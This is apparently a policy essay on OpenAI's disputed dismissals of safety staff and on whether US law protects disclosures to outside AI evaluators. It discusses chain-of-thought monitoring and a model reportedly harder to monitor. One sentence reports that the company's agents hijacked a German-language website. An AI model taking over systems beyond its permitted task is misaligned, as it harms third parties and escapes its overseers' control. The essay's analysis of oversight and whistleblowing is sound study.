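In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination.

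Her opposition to the product and the order of events do not appear to be in dispute, but they fit either explanation. A company could dismiss a manager for discriminating against a colleague, whatever she thinks of its products, but it could also get rid of a critic by looking for a complaint against her or treating a minor one more severely than usual. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the complaint, the evidence behind it and OpenAI's record in similar cases.

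### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, two days after Brockman signed the accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

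The three replied a week later with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates. Each also gave a separate account of events on social media.

#### Korbak and METR

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during its study of the attack. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason verbally, without specifying what he had said or when.

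"Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Nobody disputes that, but it leaves open whether he told METR something he should not have. The letter adds that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. OpenAI says the policies were clear. This may be the easiest of their disagreements to check, because the policies and Korbak's messages presumably still exist.

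#### Balesni and the other companies

Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to limit new designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. He could hardly negotiate this agreement without talking to people outside OpenAI.

The letter says that he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

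On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. The three researchers deny being its source and say they had no motive, since the article undermined their work on limits across companies. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak. The letter responded to rumours among staff, including one about a shared board-level memo that, by their account, the company had never raised with them.

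#### Wang and the executive's email

Wang's case does not obviously involve an outside organisation. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

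So she does not dispute opening the message. If the rest of her account is complete, dismissal seems a harsh response to a mistake she reported herself. But an employer would probably see it differently if, for instance, its records showed she had opened many such messages. OpenAI has published nothing about this.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called the matter a breach of trust. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

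The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the contact with METR and gave no specific reasons. This is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account that contact with METR was the only reason he heard. It is also slightly at odds with OpenAI's remark to NPR, because mishandling that "went beyond" the work with an evaluator would seem to include some of that work. METR declined to comment.

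By the letter's count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition on slowing AI development, and the company is not known to have dismissed them for it. This supports OpenAI's claim that it does not punish people for speaking out. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues reveals nothing confidential, and it inconveniences a company much less than telling an evaluator what went wrong.

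#### The reaction since

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), AIWI founder Karl Koch, Amber Scorah and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They add that the company kept quiet for weeks about at least one other incident, in which its agents had hijacked a German-language website, until outside investigators found it.

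That record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it is very weak evidence of whether the three researchers broke the rules. The researchers also have an obvious interest in the matter. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported the same conflicting accounts. No lawsuit over the dismissals appears to have become public by early December, so no court has required either side to produce documents.

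Wang thinks that the remaining staff have learned to expect dismissal, "without being told why", if they raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, a colleague who talks to evaluators cannot tell what to avoid while those grounds stay private.

### Whether a disclosure to an evaluator is protected

Current US law probably does not protect an employee for giving information to a private evaluator such as METR. The statutes that might cover AI staff protect reports to officials or within the company, and S. 1792 would not extend that protection to reports to evaluators. Even an evaluator with "employee-like access", which may do much the same work as an internal investigator, is not an employee.

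OpenAI's policy protects reports to "outside authorities", meaning government bodies, so it does not cover reports to METR, which is a non-profit. The EU appendix treats disclosure to civil society organisations as a form of public disclosure, which the law protects only in limited circumstances.

The right-to-warn letter treats evaluators differently. Its second and third principles both allow reports to an independent expert organisation, and METR fits that description well. OpenAI has not adopted the principles, but they show what its critics think it should allow. Suppose an employee is helping an evaluator to investigate an incident:

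| What the employee does | Existing US law | Right-to-warn principles |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over records that the company has approved | No need for protection, since there is no breach | The same |
| Tells the evaluator, without approval, that it has missed an important alert | Probably no protection | Protection, if trade secrets stay secret |
| Sends the evaluator the design of an unreleased model | Probably no protection | Probably none, unless the concern requires it and other routes have failed |
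| Tells California's attorney general about the missed alert | Protection, if the report meets the tests of SB 53 or the general statute | Protection |

The second row is the troubling one because the employee would be legally safer telling a state official who may never have heard of the test than telling the evaluator. The evaluator is the person best able to understand the alert, and is already investigating the incident under an agreement with the company.

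It is uncertain which row describes Korbak or Balesni. They present their actions as authorised work, which would put them in the first row. Neither claims to have secretly passed on a danger that OpenAI was hiding. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or just a disgruntled employee. Here, Korbak and Balesni themselves say that they were doing their jobs, and whistleblower law does little for someone whose defence is that the employer gave permission.

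The principles would not help Wang directly, because opening an email is not a disclosure. They would matter only if the email was a pretext for punishing her for something else she had said.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

To bring a retaliation claim, each of the three would first have to identify a protected report. The letter describes years of safety work and open disagreement, but it does not mention any of them telling a manager or an official that OpenAI was breaking a law or creating a catastrophic risk. They may have made such a report, but without one they could not benefit from SB 53's favorable burden of proof.

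The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for most employees, because raising concerns is their job. If a researcher makes a serious objection every two months, any dismissal will come within two months of an objection, whatever the reason for the dismissal. A dismissal a few weeks after an objection would be stronger evidence if the employee were an accountant who had complained only once in ten years.

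Broad rules make it easier to find a reason to dismiss someone. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes "mishandling restricted data", improper system access, and the use of unauthorised communication channels. Someone who messages outside researchers every day may well break one of these rules at some point, and so may many colleagues whom nobody investigates. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation emerged after a team went through all his communications. To show that a company enforced a rule selectively, a dismissed employee would need to know how it treated others who did the same thing, and those records belong to the company.

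An employer can also have two motives. OpenAI's managers might have been sincerely angry about a breach of the rules and also glad to lose a persistent critic. SB 53 allows for mixed motives, but proving that retaliation was even part of the motive usually takes internal messages that the employee can get only by suing.

OpenAI's silence about its reasons proves little. An employer may ordinarily withhold its reasons to protect the former employee's privacy, avoid a defamation claim or keep sensitive information confidential, but a company with a weak case would also stay silent. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which would avoid some of these problems, but predicted that the company would not do so.

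### What a company may need to keep secret

OpenAI's critics would not want every researcher to decide what to send outside the company. William Saunders and Aschenbrenner both complained that OpenAI guarded its models poorly. To follow their advice, a company would have to restrict who sees sensitive information, record where it goes, and sometimes dismiss people who ignore the rules.

The Hugging Face investigation was especially sensitive because the records of such an attack may contain stolen credentials, or details of flaws that other organisations have not yet fixed. A careless message could therefore help the next attacker. Balesni's negotiations raised another problem, since a company that discusses limits on model design with its competitors has to consider competition law as well as its own secrets. Executives also need to be able to write to each other in confidence about staff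 or legal advice.

Evaluators also depend on companies controlling their internal information. Companies share internal records with METR on agreed terms, and they might share less with evaluators if employees informally passed on further material. Joshua Achiam made a similar point about trust when he objected to the right-to-warn letter.

None of these reasons justifies secrecy about everything a company would like to keep private. A rival gains nothing useful from learning that managers ignored an alert, but an evaluator asked to explain an incident needs to know. Restricting this fact as strictly as a model's design protects the company's reputation more than its secrets.

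Clear written rules would settle some of these disputes in advance, and the three researchers asked OpenAI for them. The company could specify who may contact an evaluator, which kinds of information need approval, and where staff should record what they have shared. An employee could then show that she had followed the rules, or the company could identify the one she had broken. But if managers had to approve every message, they could block bad news. The rules would therefore need to let evaluators question staff privately and bar the company from punishing anyone for a truthful answer.
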